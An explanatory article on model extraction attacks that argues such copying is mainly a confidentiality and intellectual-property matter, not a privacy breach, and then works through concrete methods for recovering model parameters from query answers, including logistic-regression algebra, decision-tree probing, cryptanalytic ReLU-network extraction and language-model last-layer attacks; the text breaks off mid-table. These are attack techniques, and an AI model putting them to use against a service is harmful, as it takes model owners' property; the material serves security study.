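# Model extraction attacks and privacy: does copying a model harm the people behind its data?

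## What a model extraction attack is and who may be affected

A model extraction attack copies a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and learning from its answers. Many organisations let outsiders query their models over the internet, often for a fee per query, so an attacker can use the same access as paying customers without breaking in. In the usual set-up, described by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, the attacker has a limited number of queries, called the query budget, and uses them to build a substitute that behaves like the original. According to Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, an attacker may want the model's parameters, its architecture, the settings its developers chose before training, or only its behaviour.

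Most researchers call the attack "model extraction" or "model stealing", but Oliynyk and colleagues also found "copy attack", "duplication attack" and "mimicking attack". The original model is called the "target", "victim" or "oracle", and the copy is called the "surrogate", "substitute", "clone" or "knockoff". "Model hijacking" is a different attack, in which someone plants doctored training data so that a model performs a hidden second task (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021, *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*).

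### A hospital that sells predictions

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within thirty days of going home. It has years of records showing what staff knew about each patient at discharge and whether the patient returned. The hospital uses these records, called the training data, to train a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the formula's predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

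A toy version needs only four parameters. It first computes a score,

s = −3 + 0.4 × (admissions in the past year) + 0.05 × (days in hospital) + 0.01 × (age),

and then turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For a 70-year-old who goes home after six days and had two earlier admissions, s is −1.2 and the probability of readmission is about 23%. A neural network may have millions of parameters or far more, but it works the same way in one respect: once training ends the numbers stay fixed, and the formula runs on patients it has never met.

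The hospital now sells access to its model. Smaller clinics send a patient's details through a query interface and get an answer back. The answer may be a label ("not readmitted", since 23% is below half) or the probability itself. If the service used a language model, the answer could be a paragraph of text. Both customers and copiers learn more from a probability than from a label. De Cristofaro (2020), in *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning*, reports that most commercial services kept the model on their own machines and returned both the label and a confidence score.

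One clinic decides to stop paying for the model's predictions. It sends the model 20,000 patient descriptions and trains its own model on the descriptions and answers. De Cristofaro says a typical image-classification service charges $1 to $10 per thousand queries. At that rate, the clinic would pay $20 to $200. Medical predictions may well cost more, and the number of queries needed for a good copy depends heavily on the model and the method. Still, the clinic avoids the most laborious part of the job, which is collecting records of thousands of patients with known outcomes.

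### Who has something to lose

Rigaki and Garcia (2020), in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning*, name four actors: data owners, model owners, model consumers and adversaries. The hospital is the model owner, and the clinics are consumers, or ordinary users. The clinic that copies the model is both a consumer and an adversary, which makes it hard to spot.

"Data owner" is ambiguous here because it could mean the hospital that holds the records or the patients they describe. If a copy of the model circulates, the hospital loses sales, while its patients may lose nothing or may lose something the hospital never notices. EU data protection law uses a clearer term, "data subjects", for the people the data describes.

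Discussions of model theft tend to forget one more group, the patients of the clinics. Their details travel to the hospital with every query. So there are three secrets in play, and different people want each of them kept:

| Secret | Who could learn it | Who loses if they do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Customers and competitors | The hospital |
| The training records | Anyone who can query the model or a copy of it | The hospital's patients |
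| The queries | The hospital, or whoever runs its servers | The clinics' patients |

Cryptography can protect the queries. De Cristofaro describes protocols that let a client get a prediction without revealing its input to the server, while the server keeps its model hidden from the client. The clinic in the example used no such protocol. If its 20,000 descriptions came from real patients, it gave their details to the hospital when it copied the hospital's model.

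Industries differ in whether they worry about keeping the model or its training data secret. In *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) give financial market systems as a case where the model must stay secret and medicine as a case where the training data must. A hospital that sells predictions needs to protect both, and a measure that protects one may not protect the other.

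### Confidentiality and privacy

Confidentiality means keeping information from people who are not meant to have it, whatever the information is about. A recipe, for example, can be confidential. Privacy is people's interest in how others obtain and use information about them, so recipes and readmission formulas have no privacy interests of their own.

De Cristofaro distinguishes confidentiality from privacy a little differently. In this account, confidentiality is a design goal in which one party hides something from another, and privacy is protection against what an adversary can infer from an interaction that the system allows. Encryption therefore does not guarantee privacy, because an encrypted query still produces an answer, and the answer may reveal information. Security researchers often use "privacy" for both ideas, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges that its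 own classification does too.

In the hospital's case the two come apart easily. Say the clinic recovers all four parameters of the toy formula. The hospital's trade secret is gone. But the figure 0.4 summarises thousands of patients, and nobody can tell from it whether a particular woman was ever on the ward. The clinic has breached confidentiality, and the copying has so far cost no patient any privacy. (This depends on the kind of model. Rigaki and Garcia point out that a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, is partly made of data points from its training set, so anyone who obtained the full inside of one would be holding some patients' records.)

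Patients can have a complaint even when nobody copies the model. The hospital might have trained its commercial product on records that patients provided for their own treatment, without asking them. Or an insurer might sign up as a regular customer, pay for every query, and charge people more when the predicted risk is high. No outsider would see a record or a parameter in either case, so the security team would have nothing to report. NIST (2020) explains in a bulletin on its privacy framework that privacy risks can arise without any loss of confidentiality, and that the resulting problems include stigma, discrimination, economic loss and physical harm. De Cristofaro mentions a real dispute over DeepMind's use of medical records from the UK's National Health Service for purposes beyond direct patient care. Those records did go to an outside company, so the example is not a perfect match,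 but the objection De Cristofaro records is to the purpose.

### Attacks on the training records

Three kinds of attack go after the records themselves.

Membership inference means working out whether a person's record was in a model's training data. The attacker usually has the record already and learns only that the model's owner trained the model on it. In the hospital's case, that would show that the person had been an inpatient there.

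Model inversion means estimating features of training data from a model's answers or parameters. For example, an attacker who knows some facts about a patient and the model's prediction for that patient can infer a fact the patient never disclosed.

Training-data extraction means getting a model to reproduce parts of the records it was trained on. NIST uses the term only for generative models, which produce text or images. In *When AI forgets to forget* (2026), the law firm CMS reports MIT research that found some large models may memorise parts of de-identified health records in a way that lets a prompt retrieve sensitive details.

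Model extraction copies a model, while the similarly named training-data extraction recovers records the model was trained on. The attacks also differ in how much they reveal about a person. Wired-Gov's *Privacy attacks on AI models*, a reposted article from the UK's data protection regulator, notes that membership inference does not necessarily yield any new personal data about the individual. But if every record in the training set comes from a study of patients with one rare disease, to use NIST's example, then learning that someone's record is in the set reveals that they have the disease.

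Model inversion is the most disputed of the three, and the toy formula shows why. Someone who has the four parameters and knows that a 70-year-old had a six-day stay and a score of −1.2 can solve for the number of earlier admissions: (−1.2 + 3 − 0.3 − 0.7) / 0.4 = 2. The calculation works for any patient whose score leaks, whether or not that patient's record was in the training data. De Cristofaro argues on similar grounds that inversion often reveals only what a class of people has in common, which a working model is supposed to learn, and so does not count as a breach against the people whose records trained it. This distinction might not help the patient whose admissions were calculated, but it matters for tracing the harm. The leak comes from the patient's score and the general formula, so deleting the patient's record from the training set would not have prevented it.

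### How good is the copy?

Copying a model can mean several things, and *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard way to distinguish them. Here, O(x) is the original model's answer to an input x, C(x) is the copy's answer, and y is the true answer.

- Accuracy is the probability that C(x) = y. It measures how often the copy is right.
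- Fidelity is the probability that C(x) = O(x). In practice this is the share of test inputs on which copy and original agree, including those where both are wrong.
- Functional equivalence means that C(x) = O(x) for every possible input.

Accuracy and fidelity pull against each other whenever the original makes mistakes, because a faithful copy has to repeat them. Take 100 discharged patients whose outcomes are known:

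| Patients | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | right | right |
| 30 | wrong | right |
| 10 | right | wrong |

The original is correct for 70 of the 100 patients and the copy for 90, but their predictions match for only 60. The copy is therefore more accurate than the original but a poor reproduction of it. The clinic might get such a copy if it added its own patients' outcomes to the training data. A copy whose predictions matched the original's for 98 of the 100 patients would be a far better reproduction, and its accuracy would be between 68% and 72%.

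When two models are both right about a patient, they must agree, so their rate of agreement (fidelity) cannot fall below the sum of their accuracies minus one, here 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6. Two models that were each 99% accurate would have to agree at least 98% of the time, even if they were built independently. High agreement with a very accurate original is therefore weak evidence of copying.

Which measure an attacker cares about depends on the motive. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the service and will accept a copy that corrects the original's errors. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants to use the copy to practice a later attack on the original, perhaps an attempt to find out who was in the training data, so the copy should reproduce those errors.

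Fidelity figures need care for the same reason. Jagielski and colleagues count only agreement on labels, so if the original gives a patient a 51% chance of readmission and the copy gives 99%, the two count as agreeing because both predict readmission. But membership inference works better when the copy also reproduces the original's confidence, so a label fidelity of 95% doesn't show whether the copy would help an attacker violate the patients' privacy. Fidelity also depends on the test inputs, because two models can agree on typical patients and disagree on unusual ones.

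An attacker can recover the toy formula's actual parameters because the formula is so simple. For many neural networks, however, Jagielski and colleagues show that queries alone cannot in principle yield more than a functionally equivalent copy. In a common design, doubling the numbers that feed into a unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves every answer unchanged, so an attacker cannot tell from the answers which version the owner has. Finding different parameters in a suspect network therefore doesn't show that it wasn't copied. Testing a sample of inputs cannot establish functional equivalence either. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that checking it is NP-hard even with both sets of parameters available, which means roughly that no known method stays fast as the networks grow.

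### What an assessor has to settle

Anyone judging a real or suspected case, whether for the hospital or a regulator, does best to take the questions in this order, because the answers to the early questions limit the possible answers to the later ones.

1. What did the other party obtain, and how? Parameters and behaviour are different things to lose, and a leaked file is a different event from 20,000 queries.
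2. Is the suspect model a copy at all, or an independent model that is good at the same task?
3. Can anyone get training records, or the fact of membership, out of the copy? If so, could they have got the same from the original through its ordinary interface?
4. If no record comes out, does the copy still let someone do things to people that the original's owner would have prevented?
5. Is the copy personal data under EU law, so that whoever holds it owes duties to the patients?
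6. Which protections would have helped the hospital, and which would have helped the patients?

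## Why model extraction is classed with privacy attacks

Surveys of privacy attacks include model extraction, even though a clinic can copy the toy readmission formula without learning anything about a patient. Rigaki and Garcia count it as one of four types of attack, alongside membership inference, reconstruction (their name for model inversion and related attacks) and property inference. Property inference means working out a fact about the whole training set, such as the ratio of women to men among the patients. About 13 of the 42 papers they analyse cover extraction.

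They acknowledge that extracting a model's structure and parameters is "strictly speaking, an attack against model confidentiality". They include it because earlier authors usually group such attacks with privacy attacks, because models may come to count as personal data, and because attackers can use a copied model to carry out other attacks. Extraction would also fit their definition of a privacy attack, in which the adversary's goal is to gain knowledge that nobody intended to share.

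The three reasons are independent, and they do not all support the same conclusion. Convention is a fair reason to include a topic in a survey, since readers will look for it there. But it is not evidence that copying a model affects the people in the training data, unless the earlier work contains an argument for that.

### One heading for everything that leaks

Security engineers traditionally sort attacks by which of three properties they damage: confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a spammer gets a message past a spam filter, that is a failure of integrity. If the filter blocks so much legitimate mail that people switch it off, that is a failure of availability.

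In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added a third category to their earlier taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, which had only integrity and availability. They called it "privacy", where the traditional scheme has "confidentiality", and defined a privacy violation as one that compromises "the secrecy or privacy of the system's users". Their discussion of such violations is about training data and deals mostly with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. The attacker in that discussion may already have the classifier, and the secret is what it reveals about the records it was trained on.

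The same paper discusses reverse-engineering a classifier, but under integrity. Huang and colleagues were thinking of spammers who probe a filter to find out what it lets through. They describe a method by Lowd and Meek that estimates a linear classifier's parameters from its outputs, which is model extraction, though the paper doesn't call it that. In 2011, a leading taxonomy thus classed copying parameters as a way to fool a filter and used "privacy" only for the people in the data.

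The privacy category soon broadened. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) keeps the categories of integrity, availability and privacy, but defines a privacy violation as obtaining "private information about the system, its users or data". The word "system" makes the definition broad enough to include the model. The definition takes up only half a sentence, since the paper is mainly about fooling trained models and corrupting training data. Rigaki and Garcia cite the paper as one of their two precedents.

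The other is *SoK*, by Papernot and colleagues. They begin with the traditional scheme and define confidentiality to cover both the model and its training data. They note that only exposure of the data could affect the privacy of the people it came from, and they add privacy as a fourth property. But the 2016 preprint soon lists the risks as failures of integrity, availability and privacy, with privacy now covering what confidentiality had covered. Their overview table of attacks on trained models has two main headings, integrity and privacy, and model extraction is listed under privacy, beside membership inference and training-data extraction.

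In the version published in 2018, Papernot and colleagues tried to separate confidentiality from privacy. "Distinguishing the two notions is a result of the trust model", they write, where a trust model states who in a deployment trusts whom. If the hospital distrusts its customers and regards its model as valuable property, the model needs confidentiality. If customers distrust the hospital, or one another, their data needs protection. Learning from a model's answers can therefore be an attack on confidentiality or on privacy, depending on whose secret is at risk. The distinction is sensible, but their table still has no heading for confidentiality and lists model theft as a privacy attack.

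Another remark in the 2018 version shows why model confidentiality and training-data privacy need separate headings. Papernot and colleagues point out that attacking a model's confidentiality is trivial for someone who can already see its parameters, because there is nothing left to discover, but that person can still attack the training data. If the hospital published its model for anyone to download, it would give up its trade secret and nobody could steal the model any more. Its patients could still lose privacy if the model had memorised parts of their records.

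The precedents show that the category originally concerned people and came to include models through a change of wording. Neither Biggio and Roli's definition nor the table in *SoK* contains an argument that copying a model harms the people behind its data. In the 2018 text, Papernot and colleagues argue in a single sentence that extraction has privacy implications because models memorise at least some of their training data. This claim is about what a copier might do next, so it belongs with the stepping-stone reason.

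### From personal data to stolen models

Rigaki and Garcia base their legal reason on *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018), which argued that a model may itself be personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, if model inversion or membership inference works on it. Rigaki and Garcia report this argument correctly and add that if models do come to count as personal data, attacks against models may fall under the same scope as attacks against personal data.

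Veale and colleagues are cited for treating model extraction as a privacy matter, but their case rests on two other attacks on confidentiality, model inversion and membership inference. They mention extraction, which they call model stealing, and immediately set it aside, writing that without a further confidentiality breach it is "primarily a concern for intellectual property rather than for privacy".

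An extension can be sound even if the original authors did not make it, so it is worth setting out the steps:

1. An attacker can recover information about people from the original model.
2. The original model may therefore be personal data.
3. Someone extracts the original model.
4. That person has therefore taken personal data.

The gap is between steps 3 and 4. In extraction by query, the clinic builds a new model from the original's answers instead of obtaining the original itself, and step 1 may not be true of the new model. If the clinic has recovered the exact parameters, its copy will leak whatever the original leaks, and the argument holds. If it has trained a different kind of model on 20,000 answers, somebody has to test that model separately for leaks. For an original that holds no individual's record, like the four-parameter formula, the argument fails at step 1.

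Veale and colleagues give another reason for caution, though they don't apply it to theft. They observe that companies increasingly sell or rent out trained models where they might once have traded the underlying data, and they find this attractive for privacy in many respects because individual records can stay where they are. If the hospital sold the clinic a licence and handed over the model file, the clinic would hold the same numbers as it would after a perfect extraction, and could learn the same things about the patients from them. If the sale does not breach the patients' privacy, the lack of a licence alone cannot make the copy a breach.

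The hospital's licence might forbid the clinic to sell predictions to insurers, while someone who copies the model has made no such promise. Veale and colleagues also ask whether people should have some say over a model after a company has trained it on their data and perhaps traded it. Patients might reasonably want that, but their objection would apply to an authorised sale as well as to a theft, so it does little to explain why extraction in particular should count as a privacy attack.

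The legal reason therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Rigaki and Garcia need. Some copies of some models may contain personal data, and whether a particular copy does depends on what an attacker can extract from it. Rigaki and Garcia did present their extension as a possibility, and at the time they took models to be outside the GDPR.

### Extraction as a stepping stone

An attacker who practises on a copy pays for no further queries and leaves no traces in the owner's logs. Rigaki and Garcia mention that the attacker may use the copy to prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong, or to attempt membership inference. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, add model inversion and the recovery of training data. Experiments can show how well these follow-up attacks work on a copy. Even if they always worked,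 it would still be an open question whether extraction itself is a privacy attack.

If helping attackers mount privacy attacks were enough to make model extraction a privacy attack, it would be an integrity attack as well. Papernot and colleagues describe a case in which attackers trained a substitute for an online service called MetaMind and used it to craft inputs that the service misclassified more than 84% of the time. The attack didn't target anyone's personal data. Huang and colleagues discussed this sort of reverse-engineering under integrity, and by the same reasoning, their classification is as justified as Rigaki and Garcia's classification under privacy.

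Other techniques also make privacy attacks easier, but researchers don't class them as privacy attacks for that reason. Wang and Luan note that poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the training data, can make a model much more vulnerable to membership inference, but they still class poisoning as an attack on the model. Rigaki and Garcia report that even a defence, training a model to resist adversarial examples, tends to expose it more to membership inference.

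There is also evidence that copying a model successfully does not mean its training data is close to leaking. Rigaki and Garcia report that overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does noticeably better on them than on new cases, helps membership inference but hinders extraction. Extraction probably suffers because the model has memorised examples that the copier's own data lacks. The number of classes, or possible answers, seems to matter in the same way. A model with more classes leaks more about membership, but extraction may work less well on it.

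So the models that are easiest to copy will often reveal least about who was in the training data. But Rigaki and Garcia also cite work in which membership inference succeeded for some unusual records even though the model performed well on new cases. The hospital's model might be easy to copy and still reveal that a few patients with rare histories were in its training data.

The part of the stepping-stone reason that still holds gives an investigator good cause to test whether a copied model exposes training records. The need for a test doesn't mean that a privacy breach has already happened.

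### How later taxonomies sort it

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, try to standardise the field's terms, because researchers had used "model inversion", "attribute inference" and "reconstruction" for overlapping things. They propose four classes of inference attack: membership inference, model extraction, model inversion and property inference. They argue that extraction belongs on the list because inference, in the dictionary sense, means using known information to work out unknown information, which is what someone copying a model does.

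Wu and colleagues say that extraction, unlike the other attacks, does not seek private information about users or the training set. It targets "the privacy of released cloud models". In this context, "privacy" refers to private property, since models are expensive to build and Wu and colleagues call them private business assets. The word "confidentiality" would fit the passage equally well. Elsewhere they describe the unknown information that attackers infer as users' privacy, which by their own account is not what someone copying a model is after.

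Grouping model extraction with privacy attacks has some merit because the techniques are similar. Most of these attackers send queries and study the answers, so a limit on daily queries can hamper both a clinic that copies a model and an outsider who tests whether someone's record was in the training data. An engineer who designs the query interface therefore has good reason to consider the attacks together, but a lawyer who wants to know who has lost something needs them grouped by whom they harm.

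Wang and Luan (2026) classify attacks by what the attacker works on and what the attack yields or changes. Model inversion, membership inference and training-data extraction all use a model to obtain data, while model extraction uses one model to obtain another and has its own class. In comparing earlier surveys, Wang and Luan describe the one by Oliynyk and colleagues as covering model extraction and intellectual property theft. Veale and colleagues had also treated model extraction as an intellectual property matter.

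Wang and Luan put model extraction in a class of its own, but they can still accept that copying a model can lead to a leak, because they trace the links between classes separately. These include links where one attack hinders another. For example, a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour planted in a model during training, can make later extraction less effective. However, their scheme does not separate data about people from other data. A model trained on photographs of traffic signs can leak its training data without affecting anyone's privacy, so classing an attack as one from model to data does not establish whether the data was about anyone.

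NIST's classification uses "privacy" in both senses, so a reader who finds model extraction listed under privacy has to check whose interest the term refers to.

### What the label changes in practice

Suppose the hospital discovers the clinic's 20,000 queries and someone has to fill in an incident form.

If the form is marked "privacy attack", data protection staff will probably handle the matter. They may start preparing to warn patients, although nobody has yet found that any patient information got out. They may also choose the wrong remedy, such as differential privacy, which Rigaki and Garcia call the most prominent defence against membership inference. It limits what a model reveals about any single record, but a copier doesn't need any single record, so the clinic could go on copying. The defences against extraction that Rigaki and Garcia found mostly try to detect suspicious queries,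 which doesn't protect a patient whose record the model has memorised.

If the hospital retrains the model to reduce overfitting, it will probably protect its patients better against membership inference. But going by the pattern that Rigaki and Garcia report, retraining may also make the model easier to copy, and a single score for "privacy risk" would hide this trade-off.

If the incident is recorded on the form as "theft of intellectual property", the hospital's lawyers will estimate lost sales and look at the contract. This suits the case that Veale and colleagues describe, in which there is no further confidentiality breach. But someone has to check that there was none. The label makes it look as if this is already known, and lawyers trying to recover lost revenue have little reason to test the copy for patients' records.

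Labelling the case an "inference attack" would send it to the engineers, who can study the query logs and tighten the limits, but would leave open who has been hurt. Wang and Luan's scheme implies making two entries. The first records that the clinic built a model from the hospital's model. The second stays open until somebody tests whether patient information can be recovered from the copy, and it concerns the patients whether or not the hospital sues.

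The label "privacy attack" also affects how people read the research. Rigaki and Garcia observe that the most realistic cases in their survey come from extraction, which several teams had demonstrated against commercial services. It was still unclear how well most of the other attacks would work against deployed models. Much of the evidence at the time that privacy attacks work on real systems therefore came from the attack that has least to do with people's privacy. Anyone who uses this literature to estimate the risk to patients should count the extraction results separately.

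A privacy attack, in the technical sense, can also help the patient. Rigaki and Garcia point out that people can use membership inference to find out whether a company trained a model on their data without consent. If the hospital's terms of service banned every "privacy attack", the ban would cover a patient making that check as well as the clinic copying the model.

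## Recovering a model's parameters from its answers

The clinic in the running example sent 20,000 queries to train its copy. If it had known that the hospital's model was a four-parameter formula, it could have recovered the parameters with four queries. With larger models, success depends on how the model is built, what the interface returns and to how many decimal places. An assessor who hears that someone "stole the weights" through a query interface therefore needs to know what sort of model it was.

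### Solving a logistic regression

The hospital's formula is a logistic regression. For d features x, with weights w and a constant b called the intercept, such a model returns

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))),

where w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on. Anyone can undo the conversion from score to probability. The log-odds of the returned probability, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal w·x + b exactly, so every answer supplies one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries settle them.

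Take a model with two features, w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5:

| Input | Returned probability | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

These inputs make the arithmetic easy, but any three will do unless they lie on one straight line, in which case one equation follows from the other two. The clinic could therefore recover the hospital's formula by asking about four ordinary-looking patients, without including a suspicious one aged zero. This would cost at most four cents at the prices quoted earlier.

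Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried to recover the parameters of logistic regressions they had trained on public data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested, and the probabilities differed by less than a billionth. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the size of the training set.

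Rounding the probabilities gives only limited protection. If the service in the table returned 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the attacker would calculate b = 0.49 and w = (1.95, −0.98), and could refine these estimates with more queries. In experiments on models with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than attacks that used only labels.

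With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, and the attacker has to search for parameters that reproduce the answers. For one such model with 530 unknowns, 530 queries gave a copy that matched on all tested inputs. A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns was harder to copy, with agreement on 98.68% of test inputs after 2,225 queries and 99.96% after 11,125. The search can also settle on parameters that fit the answers well but differ from the original's, and the method is then hard to distinguish from simply training a copy.

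### Finding the branches of a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether the patient had more than two admissions, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. An input that changes slightly usually reaches the same leaf and produces the same output, so there are no useful equations to solve.

Tramèr and colleagues instead used the confidence score to identify which leaf an input reaches. If few leaves share both a label and a score, two inputs that get the same answer have probably reached the same leaf. In their example, a tree splits on a size between 0 and 100 and on a colour. The attacker sends size 50 and colour red, then keeps the colour and tries sizes 0 and 100. Both answers differ from the one for 50, so the tree must split on size both below and above 50. The attacker repeatedly halves the intervals to find the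 thresholds, 40 and 60, and tries the other colours at size 50 to see which lead to a different leaf. The attacker now has the whole rule for one leaf (red, and a size above 40 but no more than 60), and every other answer seen along the way indicates another leaf to explore.

The attack can fail when two leaves share a tag, because the attacker can miss the split between them. One spam-detection decision tree had 219 leaves but only 78 distinct tags. After 42,324 queries, the copy agreed with it on just 87.2% of test inputs.

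BigML, a prediction service that offered such trees, made the attack easier by accepting incomplete inputs. If a feature was missing, the service stopped at the question that needed it and returned the score at that point. An attacker could send an empty input to get the score at the first question, then fill in features one at a time to uncover the tree from the top. In simulations of BigML's interface, this raised agreement on the spam tree to 99.7% with about half as many queries.

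### The attacks on BigML and Amazon

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked the live services of BigML and Amazon. In each case below, the copy matched the original on 100% of tested inputs.

| Service | Model | Data set | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
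| BigML | Decision tree | German credit | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Extracting the two logistic regressions cost 7 and 15 cents at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction. BigML let customers charge one another for predictions, and anyone who expected to need more than 1,150 predictions from the credit model would have saved money by extracting it.

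These were demonstrations and not thefts. The researchers attacked only models in their own accounts, and they told the services in February 2016. They also had some help. BigML's public gallery listed the features and their ranges. Amazon had documented only part of how it prepared inputs, such as sorting numbers into bins before applying the weights, and many of the queries went into finding the edges of those bins. (The edges were quantiles of the training data, so they revealed something about the patients or customers as a group. The paper also recovered traces of individual training examples, but from a rarer type of model that has some of them built in.)

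The results are a decade old, so they are weak evidence about what either company offers today. But the algebra still works, so a hospital that sells predictions from a logistic regression and returns precise probabilities is as exposed as Amazon's customers were.

### Networks made of ReLU units

A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. In a common design, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the unit outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the input moves in a straight line, the network's output changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off. The rate then jumps by an amount that depends on the direction of movement and that unit's weights.

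A network with one hidden unit shows how to read them off. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 × max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 4) + 1.

An attacker who knows none of these numbers moves along a line, compares slopes, and closes in on the kink at (2, 0). The rest takes a few small steps of size ε around that point:

- Stepping forward and back along x₁ gives f(2 + ε, 0) + f(2 − ε, 0) − 2f(2, 0) = 6ε. Away from a kink, the result would be zero.
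- The same calculation along x₂ gives 3ε, so x₁ has twice the weight of x₂.
- Changing both inputs together gives 3ε. If the weights had the same sign it would be 9ε, so the signs are opposite and the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1.
- The unit's sum is zero at (2, 0), so with weights 2 and −1 the constant must be −4.

The overall scale stays unknown because weights of 6 and −3, a constant of −12 and an outer multiplier of 1 would give the same answers.

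In a larger network, other units contribute to the slope on both sides of the kink, so the attacker also has to work out which side the unit is switched on. Researchers call a unit's weights, up to scale and sign, its signature, and treat finding the sign as a separate step. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and repeat the procedure for the second layer.

These attacks have mostly advanced by reaching deeper into the network. Jagielski and colleagues, who defined accuracy and fidelity, estimated the slopes from ordinary outputs, but only for a small number of layers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated the problem like breaking a cipher and, according to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries. Their search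 for the signs could take twice as long with each extra unit, which limited them to networks with about three hidden layers.

In 2024, Canales-Martínez and co-authors found a much faster way to recover the signs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) overstates their result by crediting them with extracting a network of 1.2 million parameters. Liu and colleagues point out that the experiment started with the signatures already known and recovered only the signs. They also note that, in practice, nobody had been able to recover signatures past the third hidden layer. A later team spent 36 hours on a fourth layer of 16 units and recovered six of them.

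Liu and colleagues then carried out the first complete extractions of networks with eight hidden layers, each with only eight units. Extracting the larger network, which classified small photographs and had about 25,000 parameters, took under 20 hours and more than 900 million queries. At $1 per thousand queries, the lowest price De Cristofaro gives, those queries would cost over $900,000.

The attack recovered 99.9% of the weights that affect the larger network's output, but the missing weights still affected the output for about 27% of inputs. Most of the weights are in the first layer, which connects 3,072 input values to eight units, and the attack recovered that layer completely. A single missing weight in the fourth layer affected the output for almost a quarter of inputs. When the researchers doubled the width to 16 units per layer, the attack got stuck at the seventh layer.

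These attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, can send any input, and sees the raw output calculated with 64-bit precision. Commercial networks often run at 16 bits or fewer. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) eased the precision requirement somewhat by combining all of a network's outputs instead of using one, which helped most at 32 bits. But *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) still rules these attacks out for its own test models, which are larger image networks running at 16 bits.

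Deep layers remain hard to recover even when the attacker has far more access than a customer. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, gave their attack the original's gradients, internal values and parameters. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest network, it recovered no ReLU units. It recovered 51 to 57 units when the network used "leaky" ReLUs, which let a fraction of a negative sum through instead of outputting zero. Other papers, including *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), extend the approach to further types of unit. The 2026 paper on GLU blocks deals with a component of many language models, but the attacker queries the block on its own, which no commercial interface allows.

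### When the service returns only labels

Suppose the two-feature model from the table returns only "yes" or "no". An attacker can search for inputs where the answer flips. Two such inputs, (−0.25, 0) and (0, 0.5), determine the line 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0 that separates the two answers. Weights of (4, −2) and an intercept of 1 also produce this line, so the attacker can predict every label but not the probabilities behind them.

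Extraction also takes more queries when the model returns only labels. For logistic regressions with two classes, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to find the boundary precisely, 50 times as many as when the model returned probabilities. Those queries would still cost the clinic only $2 to $20.

In a ReLU network, the boundary between two labels consists of flat pieces and bends where a unit switches on or off. An attacker can follow the boundary to find these bends and use them to work out the units' signatures. The early version of this attack needed a manageable number of queries but an exponential amount of computing. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reduced the computing and tested the method on an image classifier with hidden layers of 256, 256, 256 and 64 units. For each layer, the experiments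 assumed that the attacker had already recovered all the earlier layers perfectly, but in a real attack, errors in one layer carry over into the next. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) also disputes the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time.

### The last layer of a language model

A language model chooses its next token, which is a word or part of one, by giving every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit and turning the scores into probabilities. The earlier layers reduce the prompt to a list of h numbers called the hidden vector, where h is the hidden width. The last layer calculates the scores by multiplying this vector by a matrix W that has one row for each token. One version of the open model LLaMA has a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its 32,000 scores all come from 4,096 numbers and cannot all vary independently.

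A model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four shows what follows. If the hidden vector is (a, b), let the four scores be a, b, a + b and 2a − b. Three prompts might give these answers:

| Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1, −1 |
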